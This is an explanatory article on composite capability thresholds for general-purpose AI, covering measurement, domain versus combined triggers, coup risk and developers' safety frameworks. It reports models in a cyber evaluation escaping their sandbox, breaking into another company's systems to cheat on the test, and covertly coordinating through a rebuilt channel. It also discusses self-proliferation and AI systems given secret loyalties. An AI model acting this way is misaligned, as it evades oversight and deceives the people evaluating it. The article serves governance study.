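# Composite capability thresholds for general-purpose AI

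## What is a composite capability threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model that triggers a duty for the developer, such as further testing, stronger safeguards or a pause. Developers began to publish these thresholds in late 2023. Most cover one field at a time, and the same fields recur from company to company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry association whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, advanced cyber attacks, and autonomous behaviour that conflicts with human intentions. A composite capability threshold applies instead to a combination of abilities across several fields. It is meant to catch general-purpose models, which handle many kinds of task, when they are fairly good in every field without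 being extreme in any.

Suppose testers score models from 0 to 100 in each of twelve fields, where 100 matches the best human experts. One model, the specialist, scores 92 in biological weapons work and 20 in every other field. Another, the generalist, scores 60 in all twelve. It can write working software, troubleshoot a laboratory procedure and draft a persuasive letter, but a good professional would do each better. A regulator could set either a separate cutoff of 80 for each field or a cutoff of 50 for the average across all twelve.

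| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Score in biological weapons work | 92 | 60 |
| Score in each of the other eleven fields | 20 | 60 |
| Average of the twelve scores | 26 | 60 |
| Reaches 80 in at least one field | yes | no |
| Reaches an average of 50 | no | yes |

The twelve separate cutoffs flag only the specialist, and the cutoff on the average flags only the generalist. A regulator who replaced the first rule with the second would therefore miss the model with the most dangerous single skill. Lowering every separate cutoff to 60 would flag the generalist, but it would also flag any narrow model that scores 60 in one field and is useless in the rest. Thresholds on single fields cannot distinguish a broadly able model from a narrow one with the same top score, but this arithmetic does not show that the generalist is dangerous.

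Depth and breadth are separate properties, and some schemes for classifying AI rate them separately. "Levels of AGI", Google DeepMind's scheme for grading progress towards artificial general intelligence, puts performance on one axis and generality on another, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). It has two levels of generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel found this too coarse and proposed five, which appear in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). At the lowest level, an agent masters one task, such as a single game, and cannot transfer the skill even to closely related fields. At the third, it works across fields that require different abilities, such as linguistic and logical ones. The fourth level covers most fields of human thought, and the fifth covers all of them. Anyone who writes a composite threshold has to decide how many fields an AI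 must work in and how well it must perform in each.

### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models on the same work. One example is VCT, a virology test from the biosecurity group SecureBio. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models score about 52% on it, compared with roughly 22% for human experts.

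A domain is a field of ability that testers score separately. Developers' safety frameworks divide ability by the route to harm, into domains such as biology and cyber offence. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) divides it by the kind of thinking involved, into domains such as "quantitative and logical reasoning". A threshold can combine domains of either sort. A high combined score across routes to harm indicates that a model could assist with many dangerous projects, whereas a high combined score across kinds of thinking indicates general competence, and connecting that to harm needs a further argument.

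A domain threshold is a capability threshold for one domain. An example from an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. A composite threshold is a capability threshold for abilities across several domains, such as the cutoff of 50 on the average of twelve scores.

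A general-capability index is a single score computed from a model's results on many benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index only measures capability, and it becomes part of a threshold when someone attaches a cutoff and a consequence to it.

### Measurement, cutoff and duty

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form of such a rule: if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or further development where necessary until they are. The rule needs a measurement, a cutoff on that measurement, and a duty that applies when a model reaches the cutoff.

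Carnegie's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The capability is advising a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may deploy a model with this capability only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A developer who cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep a copy of it.

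Measuring whether a model meets the threshold is the hard part. The ideal experiment would give determined novices some money, basic equipment and access to the model, ask them to build the weapon, and compare them with a control group that had everything except the model. Nobody can run that experiment, but researchers could substitute a harmless pathogen that poses similar laboratory problems, or have a human expert play the part of a future model over a chat channel to learn which steps need expert help. As of 2024 they mostly used much simpler tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology.

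Simple tests of this sort can help rule out a capability but can't confirm it. A model that does badly on biology questions is unlikely to be able to replace an expert adviser, but one that does well may or may not be able to. Carnegie therefore proposes a buffer, so that the duty takes effect when tests suggest that the capability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into making a model show its full ability. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with another, or with better tools. A model can also score above its real ability if it has memorised similar tasks from its training data.

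The same three parts appear when the measurement is an index. Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for AI systems that speed up AI research itself, and they build it on the Epoch index. Their quantity is the rate at which a company's best score rises:

rate = (score of the new model − score of an earlier model) ÷ (time between the two releases)

The threshold is crossed if the index score rises at least five times as fast as its historical trend over a period of at least three months. The test case was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, which is a rise of about 43.6 points a year. The baseline, taken from two older Claude models, was about 16.4 points a year, so the ratio was roughly 2.7, below the threshold. The scores were read off a chart,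 so these figures are slightly imprecise, but the error is hardly large enough to raise the ratio to 5. The proposal sets a measurement and a cutoff, but what a company must do after a crossing still depends on its own framework, or on a regulator with the power to enforce one.

### Triggers for examination and triggers for restriction

The duties that thresholds trigger vary widely in how much they burden developers. An examination trigger is a threshold that leads to closer scrutiny of a model, by requiring the developer to notify a regulator or run further tests. A restriction trigger is a threshold that limits what the developer may do with the model, by requiring the developer to hold back a release or stop training.

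A rough measure may be good enough for deciding which models to examine but not which to restrict, because the mistakes have different consequences. If a regulator examines a harmless model, the developer pays for unnecessary tests, which then clear the model. Restricting a harmless model deprives the public of a useful product, and the mistake stands unless someone has provided for a review. A regulator can therefore set the threshold for examination low, accepting many false alarms in order to miss fewer dangerous models.

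Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, apply this reasoning to the amount of computation used in training. They would use it to select models for scrutiny, then choose safeguards based on the evaluations that follow. They also allow for an intermediate case, in which a developer adopts precautionary safeguards based on the compute figure and may drop them later if they turn out to be unnecessary.

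Developers' frameworks commonly contain a similar sequence. As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, a model first reaches an "enabling capability" threshold (Meta's example is doctoral-level proficiency in biology), which calls for more rigorous assessment and perhaps stronger baseline security. The developer then applies a second test to decide whether it can safely release the model or train it further with existing safeguards.

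Composite thresholds also make it harder to decide what to restrict. If a model crosses a biology threshold, its developer can start by restricting requests about pathogens. Crossing a composite threshold shows that the model is broadly capable but does not indicate which requests to block, and restricting everything would mostly affect harmless uses. Some safeguards do not depend on the domain, though. Protecting the weights from theft makes sense for any very capable model, and a composite threshold could more plausibly trigger that than a ban on release.

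### Compute, capability and risk

A threshold can be set on a model's training compute, on the capabilities that tests reveal, or on risk, meaning the harm that an analyst expects. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats training compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure, but risk is the one that matters in itself.

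Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In Heim and Koessler's example, an Nvidia A100 chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second completes about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 would take about 53,000 chips running for a week. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check it. The total directly measures only the size of the training effort, not anything the finished model does.

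Capability tests measure how a model performs on particular tasks, with particular prompts and tools, and testers infer a more general ability from the results. These tests indicate danger more directly than a count of operations does, but they require a trained model, and good tests take time. Heim and Koessler conclude that capability evaluations are, for now, unsuitable as the first filter, which should rest on something a regulator can measure early and cheaply.

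Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and no test measures it directly, so analysts have to estimate it. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected number of attacks in a year by the probability that an attack succeeds and by the harm each success would cause. Analysts can base these estimates on records for cyber attacks. For sophisticated biological attacks, the researchers found that none of the three quantities is observable, so the inputs are expert guesses that nobody can check against events. The estimate also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well prepared society is. A developer who publishes a model's weights can raise the expected harm without changing the model's abilities.

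Other industries set limits on risk. Under US aviation rules, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think risk is also the ideal basis for decisions about AI, but they consider risk estimates too unreliable to be the only basis. They recommend that companies use compute as an initial filter, use risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

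### Three families of composite trigger

A compute presumption treats a model as highly capable once its training compute passes a stated figure, unless the developer shows otherwise. In the EU's AI Act, the figure is 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). An index with a cutoff combines many benchmark results into one score and compares it with a fixed number or with an existing model's score. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) takes this approach, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as its illustrative standard. A logical rule over domains marks each domain as a pass or a fail and acts on the pattern. For example, the scheme of Burden and colleagues checks whether a model passes at least two of four domains, and uses the result to decide whether the model counts as general-purpose, not whether it is dangerous. Outside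 experts engaged by the European Commission's research service proposed both the index and the domain rule, and both groups left the choice of cutoff to the authorities.

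## Why might many moderate capabilities be dangerous together?

The main argument for composite thresholds is that some harms require a chain of different tasks. A group that wants to black out a region has to choose the right substations, break into the operator's network, understand the industrial equipment it finds there, stay undetected, pay for the work and time the attack. Failure at any of these tasks ends the plan. An outstanding hacker who cannot understand the equipment can get into the network but cannot cause the blackout, while someone fairly good at all six tasks has a chance of succeeding.

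### An invented six-stage plan

Suppose a plan has six stages that must all succeed, and the chance of success at each stage is independent of the others. In this invented example, a generalist model succeeds at each stage with probability 0.7, so it completes the plan with probability 0.7^6, or 11.8%. A specialist succeeds at the first stage with probability 0.95 and at each of the other five with probability 0.3, so it completes the plan with probability 0.95 × 0.3^5, or 0.2%. The generalist is about fifty times as likely to complete the plan, but a domain threshold of 0.8 at every stage flags only the specialist.

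Tightening the domain thresholds would reduce this risk but would also flag many narrow models. A model with a success rate of 0.79 at every stage stays under all six thresholds and completes the plan 24% of the time. To keep the completion rate below 1% for models under all six thresholds, a regulator would have to lower each threshold to about 0.46.

The size of the generalist's advantage depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following variations show.

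| Chance of completing the plan | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, one attempt at each stage | 11.8% | 0.2% |
| Alone, up to two attempts at each stage | 56.8% | 3.4% |
| Alone, up to five attempts at each stage | 98.6% | 39.9% |
| Alone, if the stages are as closely linked as possible | 70% | 30% |
| Helping a team that is weak only at the first stage | 41.3% | 56.1% |

Stages of a real plan are seldom independent. If a single factor, such as how well the target is defended, largely determined the outcome of every stage, the generalist would finish up to 70% of the time and the specialist up to 30%. Dependence can also lower the chance of success, because an unnoticed mistake at the second stage may ruin the fifth. Multiplying the probabilities for each stage gives the correct overall chance only if each one is the chance of success given what happened earlier in the plan.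 Tests that examine each skill separately, without carrying over the results of earlier stages, do not measure these conditional probabilities.

Second attempts help both models, but they help the specialist proportionally more because they make its weak stages more likely to succeed. A second attempt is possible only if the planner can tell that a stage has failed and the failure has not alerted anyone. A group rarely gets a second attempt at a coup, unlike in debugging, where a programmer can rerun faulty code thousands of times.

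The most important assumption is that the model works alone. Suppose a skilled team succeeds at each of the last five stages with probability 0.9 but at the first with probability only 0.05. Unaided, it completes the plan 3% of the time. With the generalist's help at the first stage it succeeds 41.3% of the time, and with the specialist's help 56.1%. The specialist is now the more dangerous model, as the domain threshold indicated. If the team's weak point is at any other stage, the generalist is again more dangerous, with the team succeeding 41.3% of the time with its help and 18.7% with the specialist's. Breadth therefore matters most when no skilled people are involved, as when the model helps an isolated novice or acts by itself.

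### Combinations of dangerous capabilities

The idea that combinations of capabilities deserve attention goes back to *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper defines extreme risks as harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or comparable disruption of the social and political order. Harm on that scale is hard to cause, and the paper observes that even well-resourced terrorist groups often fail at it.

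"Model evaluation for extreme risks" predicts that the riskiest scenarios will combine several dangerous capabilities, and it calls for research into which combinations are worst. It lists nine such capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation. Self-proliferation itself involves several steps, in which a model escapes its environment, earns money, buys computing power and uses it to run many other AI systems.

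Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its "capability profile" would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. This is a composite test in outline, since it judges the model's abilities together. But they give no formula, and they acknowledge that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply an ability the model lacks. Their list of dangerous capabilities also leaves out generally useful skills that may be relevant, such as understanding text and browsing the web. They were therefore concerned with several dangerous skills occurring together, and a threshold on ordinary competence across many fields goes a step beyond their argument.

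Work on measuring these combinations has moved slowly. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for dangerous-capability tests, describes the closest earlier work as tied to one vendor, limited to one capability, or reported as separate measurements that cannot be combined into one profile. This description supports the case for the paper's own framework, so it may overstate the gap. Still, without comparable measurements, researchers can hardly test which combinations are dangerous.

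### Ladders and gates

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), by Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the chain from the attacker's side. It defines a gate as the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The actor climbs towards the gate on a ladder whose rungs are resources such as expertise, money, materials, staff and access. A state or a criminal organisation starts with many of the rungs, and AI can add some of the missing ones. The gate's height indicates how hard the harm is for that actor to achieve, regardless of how bad the harm would be.

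On this account, a modest ability can be decisive if it meets the last remaining requirement for causing harm. Even a very strong ability can be harmless if other requirements are still unmet. For example, a model may write excellent propaganda for someone who has no audience, or explain uranium enrichment to someone who has no centrifuges.

Biology offers some evidence that AI can greatly improve one stage of a task without a similar improvement in completing the whole task. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a separate laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on completing a multistage task. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result may not hold for later models, and the lack of a significant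 effect does not prove that AI had no effect.

The opposite arrangement, a narrow tool in expert hands, has already worked. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models specialised in genomes to propose thousands of designs for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300. Only 16 were viable, but the team could make many attempts and did the filtering, DNA synthesis and screening itself. This is close to the last row of the table, with a skilled team completing the stages that its specialist model could not.

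Broad AI assistance could matter for nuclear weapons when an actor already has the physical means to build them. CSIS cites David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argued in 2025 that AI could help states with existing scientific staff and a nuclear industry to arrange centrifuges, analyse reactors, simulate designs and manage procurement. No single contribution would have to be extraordinary for the combination to matter. An ordinary person using the same model would still lack fissile material.

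However, a long chain can stay within one domain. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The models exploited an unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges, moved between systems and took information that helped them cheat on the test. All of these stages belong to cyber offence, so a cyber threshold based on complete attacks would cover them. The argument for a composite threshold applies only to chains whose stages fall in different domains.

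Musheno concludes that models do not grow more dangerous evenly across domains as they become more intelligent. He recommends separate tests of what novices, experts, organisations and states can achieve with and without a model. This poses a problem for composite thresholds, because a combined score describes only the model and leaves out the capabilities an actor already has.

### Seizing power with fewer people

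A seizure of power is the harm that depends most clearly on breadth. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) examines this risk. Anyone who overthrows a government today needs help from many people, including soldiers who follow orders, officials who keep the ministries running and analysts who identify opponents. Any of these people can refuse, stall or warn someone. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, the plotters could do without these people's cooperation.

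The fewer helpers a plot needs, the more likely it is to avoid refusal or exposure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each essential helper independently has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing the plot. The chance that none of them does so is 0.6% with 100 helpers, 36% with 20 and 77% with five. Real helpers' choices aren't independent, because they watch one another. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* notes that scholars therefore model coups as coordination games, in which each person's choice depends on what the others seem likely to do. It also argues that democracies resist coups through legitimacy, professional norms and the spread of veto powers among institutions, and that each of these protections assumes a usurper who needs many people.

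People's refusal to follow orders has mattered in practice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control over nuclear weapons with averting worldwide nuclear war, and questions whether military AI could leave room for the same kind of disobedience. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar point about civilian government, where automated decisions remove the discretion officials now exercise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats loyal automated militaries and bureaucracies as a single mechanism that could concentrate power.

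Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three risk factors. Institutions might build AI systems that are openly loyal to their leaders, someone might give AI systems secret loyalties, or a few people might gain exclusive access to the abilities a coup requires, such as persuasion, strategy, weapons development and cyber offence. *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, explains how the loyalties could work. A military might train its AI systems to obey a head of state rather than the law. Or a company might hide a loyalty in its systems, which then pass it on to the next generation of AI, until armies and ministries rely on AI systems that share it.

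Breadth matters because governing involves many different jobs. A ruler with obedient robot soldiers but no AI administrators still needs people to collect taxes, run the courts and keep the electricity on, and those people keep their leverage. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), list the sources of that leverage as people's labour, their market power, their role in the armed forces and the need for their cooperation in governing. Automation would have to erode all of these before most people lost their leverage over the state. They add that a ruler depends on a smaller coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who can remove a leader, and that loyal AI systems could displace this coalition.

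To replace people in this way, an AI clerk only has to be about as good as the clerk it replaces and cheap enough to run in large numbers. This is the best argument for watching moderate ability across many fields. But it supports only part of the Forethought account, because the danger from exclusive access involves abilities beyond the human level in fields such as weapons development and strategy. The flat generalist in the six-stage example does not have such abilities.

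### Critics and later work

A coup plotter may need only one strong AI capability, not many. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from spring 2026, argues that a single strong capability can let a smaller coalition carry out a coup. Its example is Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities by itself. A small group with such a tool could disrupt important digital infrastructure at a decisive moment. If armies relied on autonomous weapons, the group could disable some and take control of others. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a successful coup, even without better technology, because they persuaded other forces to stand aside.

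The hacking route still depends on broad abilities, but in the military's systems rather than the attackers'. Attackers can seize robot soldiers only after a military has replaced human ones, and then they need only skill at hacking. A composite threshold on the attackers' own model would therefore miss them, but one applied to the military's systems might at least mark the point at which replacement became practical.

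Some doubt that anyone would dare to use AI to seize power. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a leader who did so would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to keep it in check, which would give misaligned systems a chance to take power themselves. 80,000 Hours agrees that this fear might deter some plotters. It also lists other reasons why power could stay distributed: the ceiling on abilities such as persuasion may be low, AI may speed up AI research only slightly, and voters, civil society and the media will resist if they can see what is happening. It still rates the risk among the world's most pressing problems.

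*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself amount to catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, so any such story must also explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The replacement argument partly explains why correction could fail, since strikes, mutinies and official resistance all rely on people being needed, but it accounts less fully for why elections and courts would fail.

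In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said she thinks extreme concentration of power could come about without a coup. She doubts that checks and balances, which evolved over centuries at human speed, will work at the speed of AI. 80,000 Hours describes one way this could happen. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue, the government would lose a practical reason to serve its citizens, even if elections continued. This gradual path involves no attack, so a test for attack skills would find little sign of it.

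### Would a domain threshold trip first?

The main objection to this argument is that a composite threshold would add nothing, because thresholds for single domains would already have flagged any dangerous generalist model. To replace officials, soldiers and analysts, a model would have to plan over long periods, use software, deal with people and recover from its mistakes. Training that produces those abilities would probably also make the model an excellent hacker, a persuasive speaker or a capable AI researcher. If so, it would cross a domain threshold long before it could run a ministry.

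Experience so far favours the objection. CSIS notes that training rewards skills that are easy to check, such as coding, and that cyber ability has therefore advanced faster than other abilities. Anthropic limited access to Mythos because of its cyber skills, well before anyone had an AI system that could replace a civil service. The AI-research route would probably trigger a warning too, because a company that pulled far ahead of its rivals would most likely do so by automating its own research, and a threshold on that ability would already apply. Real training may never produce the flat profile in the six-stage example.

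One reply is that the order in which thresholds trip depends on where the developer sets them, and a model can be just below several high cutoffs at once. There may also be no threshold for the relevant ability, since the domains most common across developers' frameworks leave out persuasion, political strategy and routine office work. The LessWrong post adds that automation can shift power away from workers without any company having a decisive lead, so this shift could happen gradually, without the burst of AI research that would trip a threshold. These points show that the order is not guaranteed, but not that a generalist with no standout ability is likely. That depends on how closely dangerous abilities rise with general ones.

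The stronger reply is that the safeguards triggered by a domain threshold for cyber capabilities, such as blocking requests for attack code or restricting access to approved users, do little about a head of state or company executive who already controls the system. Restricting access can even strengthen their position. After limiting Mythos, Anthropic gave selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, access for defensive work through Project Glasswing. The Effective Altruism Forum post calls this sensible and a useful precedent, but notes that a private company was deciding, by its own criteria, who could use a strategically important tool and who could prepare to defend against it. The post considers this access problem nearer than a model staging a coup itself.

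This second reply supports different duties more than a different measurement. A regulator could attach rules about access and command to an existing cyber or AI-research threshold, or impose them on every leading developer without any threshold. A composite threshold would be worth adding if it identified more accurately than those alternatives when AI could replace large numbers of people, but nobody has yet shown that it would. It looks weak as an early warning of models with similar ability across many fields, because real models have been better in some fields than others.

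### Copies and command

Capability scores, whether for one domain or many, do not measure how many copies of a model are running. In the six-stage example, the specialist completes the plan in only 0.2% of attempts, but a thousand independent attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success. The generalist would need 19 attempts for the same chance. A group with enough computing power could therefore make up for a poor score, as long as early failures did not alert its target. Copies can also work together. CSIS describes how, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models coordinated their cheating through a channel on shared infrastructure, and rebuilt the channel within days after the company patched the vulnerabilities.

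The number of copies of a model that an organisation can run depends on the hardware it controls. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Publishing a model's weights lets anyone obtain the model, but few organisations can run a million copies. A regulator who wanted to know whether AI could replace an army or a ministry would need figures on computing capacity and deployment as well as test results.

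Benchmark scores also don't measure whom a model obeys. Models with identical results on every benchmark could refuse an unlawful order, obey a president who gave one, or secretly serve the company that trained them. Shevlane and colleagues proposed separate evaluations of how models behave, but their paper did not cover structural risks, which depend heavily on social and political forces. 80,000 Hours suggests auditing models for secret loyalties, training them to follow the law, and writing contracts between governments and AI companies so that no single party gains too much influence. The LessWrong post proposes requiring several people to authorise any consequential action by an AI system, which would restore some of the need for cooperation that automation removes.

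## Do developers' safety frameworks use general-capability triggers?

Developers' published safety frameworks set formal thresholds separately for each domain. Companies consider general capability earlier, when deciding which models to test closely. Since the security incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also tied some safeguards and restrictions to general capability, but they announced these in posts and essays separate from their frameworks.

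### Which domains have thresholds

In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum surveyed its members' safety frameworks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each had one, and every framework covered at least two of three domains: CBRN weapons, advanced cyber attacks and autonomous behaviour.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the two capability levels in each domain. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. OpenAI judges each domain separately, so a model just below High in all three reaches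 no threshold.

OpenAI first assigned the Critical level in September 2026, to its model Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. That finding alone required stronger safeguards, regardless of what Astra could do in biology.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the four risks that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI always requires providers of the most capable models to assess. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the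 AI Act.

Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks from their models, and an appendix to the Code mentions concentration of power as one to consider. A provider could therefore add a risk that arises from a model's broad capabilities, such as AI replacing soldiers and officials, and set tiers for it. Much depends on the provider's judgement. OpenAI's document includes a step for identifying risks, but its tiers cover only the four compulsory risks.

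### Thresholds on AI research and autonomy

These frameworks treat automated AI research as one domain, but the work takes many abilities. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical threshold is fully automated AI research, which could be shown by a superhuman AI research scientist, or by a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

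To do research, a model has to plan experiments, write code, notice when a result looks wrong and decide what to try next. OpenAI doesn't need a rule for aggregating these abilities because the job already combines them. A model that codes very well but chooses useless experiments will produce little research. Fast coding can make up for some poor choices, since the model can try more ideas, but only as far as it would in a real laboratory. With an average of test scores, someone has to choose how much strength in one ability offsets weakness in another.

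The drawback of defining a threshold by a job is that it only counts the abilities the job requires. A model could automate AI research while being mediocre at calming a crowd, negotiating with suppliers or handling viruses, because the research requires little of these skills. A model could also be good enough to replace most of a civil service without being able to improve its own training. The threshold therefore covers an important combination of abilities, but not the one the seizure-of-power argument depends on.

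The tests can also be narrower than the threshold. For autonomy, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* mentions SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. Another example is RE-Bench, which compares models with human experts on research-engineering tasks. Fixing a reported software bug shows much more about coding than about judgement. A company that relied mainly on such tests would measure only part of the ability its threshold describes.

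Thresholds on autonomy are less settled. The Frontier Model Forum uses the category for AI systems that act against human intentions and for systems that rapidly improve themselves, and it notes that neither has historical precedents or established methods of assessment. In 2025, OpenAI made long-range autonomy a research category, so the company studies the ability but has not set High and Critical levels for it. The lack of levels is a considerable gap, because autonomy would probably do more than any other ability to help a moderately skilled system complete whole projects.

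### Why developers choose domains

According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its potential harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. General competence fits these five criteria poorly. It is measurable, but its harms depend on how people use it, and most of what a competent model does is harmless.

The Frontier Model Forum gives a similar reason. Its members use threat modelling to look for a credible pathway from a model to extreme harm. Analysts work out how a particular kind of attacker would use the model and what would otherwise stop them. If the obstacle is laboratory skill, the developer knows what to test and which requests to block. The developer could not learn this from a finding that the model is generally competent. The Forum also points out that dangerous abilities are often closely related to valuable ones, as in drug discovery,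 so a broad restriction would limit valuable uses too.

This method works only for dangers that analysts have identified and kept on the list. Critics objected when OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025. The LessWrong post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that it could not cope with a model at the level OpenAI had previously called Critical. The post adds that a company has to track such risks long before they become problems. This is a good argument for restoring the persuasion threshold, but a weaker one for a composite threshold, because adding domains to the list would also address the concern.

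The Frontier Model Forum's own account of testing, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, gives better support for watching general capability. A "bottleneck assessment" checks whether a model can remove an obstacle that experts consider essential to an attack. The Forum warns that experts may choose the wrong obstacle, so that a model fails the test and still helps an attacker in some other way. Testing models one at a time can also miss an attacker who uses one model for ideas and another for practical details. A general measure would not reveal either problem directly, but an unexpected jump in it could prompt a developer to look beyond the obstacles it already tests for.

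### General triggers that lead to testing

Developers already use general measures to decide how much testing a model needs. The practices that the Frontier Model Forum describes fit together roughly as follows:

1. Some developers set a minimum amount of training compute, below which a model skips the dangerous-capability assessments unless it has a specialised purpose, such as working with biological sequences.
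2. Models that the developer expects to remain well below the frontier on broad measures also usually skip them. One such measure is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions.
3. During training, some developers track "leading indicators", such as general benchmark scores, and look for departures from the pattern of earlier models.
4. If a model has improved markedly or may be near a threshold, the developer runs bottleneck assessments in the dangerous domains.
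5. If the model clears all the obstacles that experts have identified, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or simulate large parts of an attack.

Comparing a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks takes days, while bottleneck assessments can take a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. Because the early stages are quick and the general measure serves here as an examination trigger, developers can include too many models at first without much extra work.

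Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, Microsoft tests its most advanced models on benchmarks of general abilities, including reasoning, mathematics, planning and software engineering, which it regards as precursors of dangerous capabilities. If a model shows frontier-level ability on these benchmarks, Microsoft assesses it more deeply for risks in CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and advanced autonomy. This resembles a composite threshold, but it triggers only further testing, and any safeguards depend on the results in those three domains.

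The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used a measure of overall progress to decide when a model needed a full assessment. One was required if the model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed. Effective compute adjusts the number of training operations for better algorithms, so getting twice as much from each operation doubles it. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation also triggered a full assessment. Those improvements can make a model more capable with little extra training compute, so a rule based on compute alone would miss them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, dated February 2026.

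Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, used a simpler trigger. Its 2024 policy set a threshold of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming benchmark. Once a model passed that score, Magic had to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before developing the model much further or releasing it. This let a small company postpone expensive work until its models were capable enough to need it. The weakness is that Magic used one coding score as a proxy for every other danger, which makes sense only if its models become dangerous no sooner than they become good at programming.

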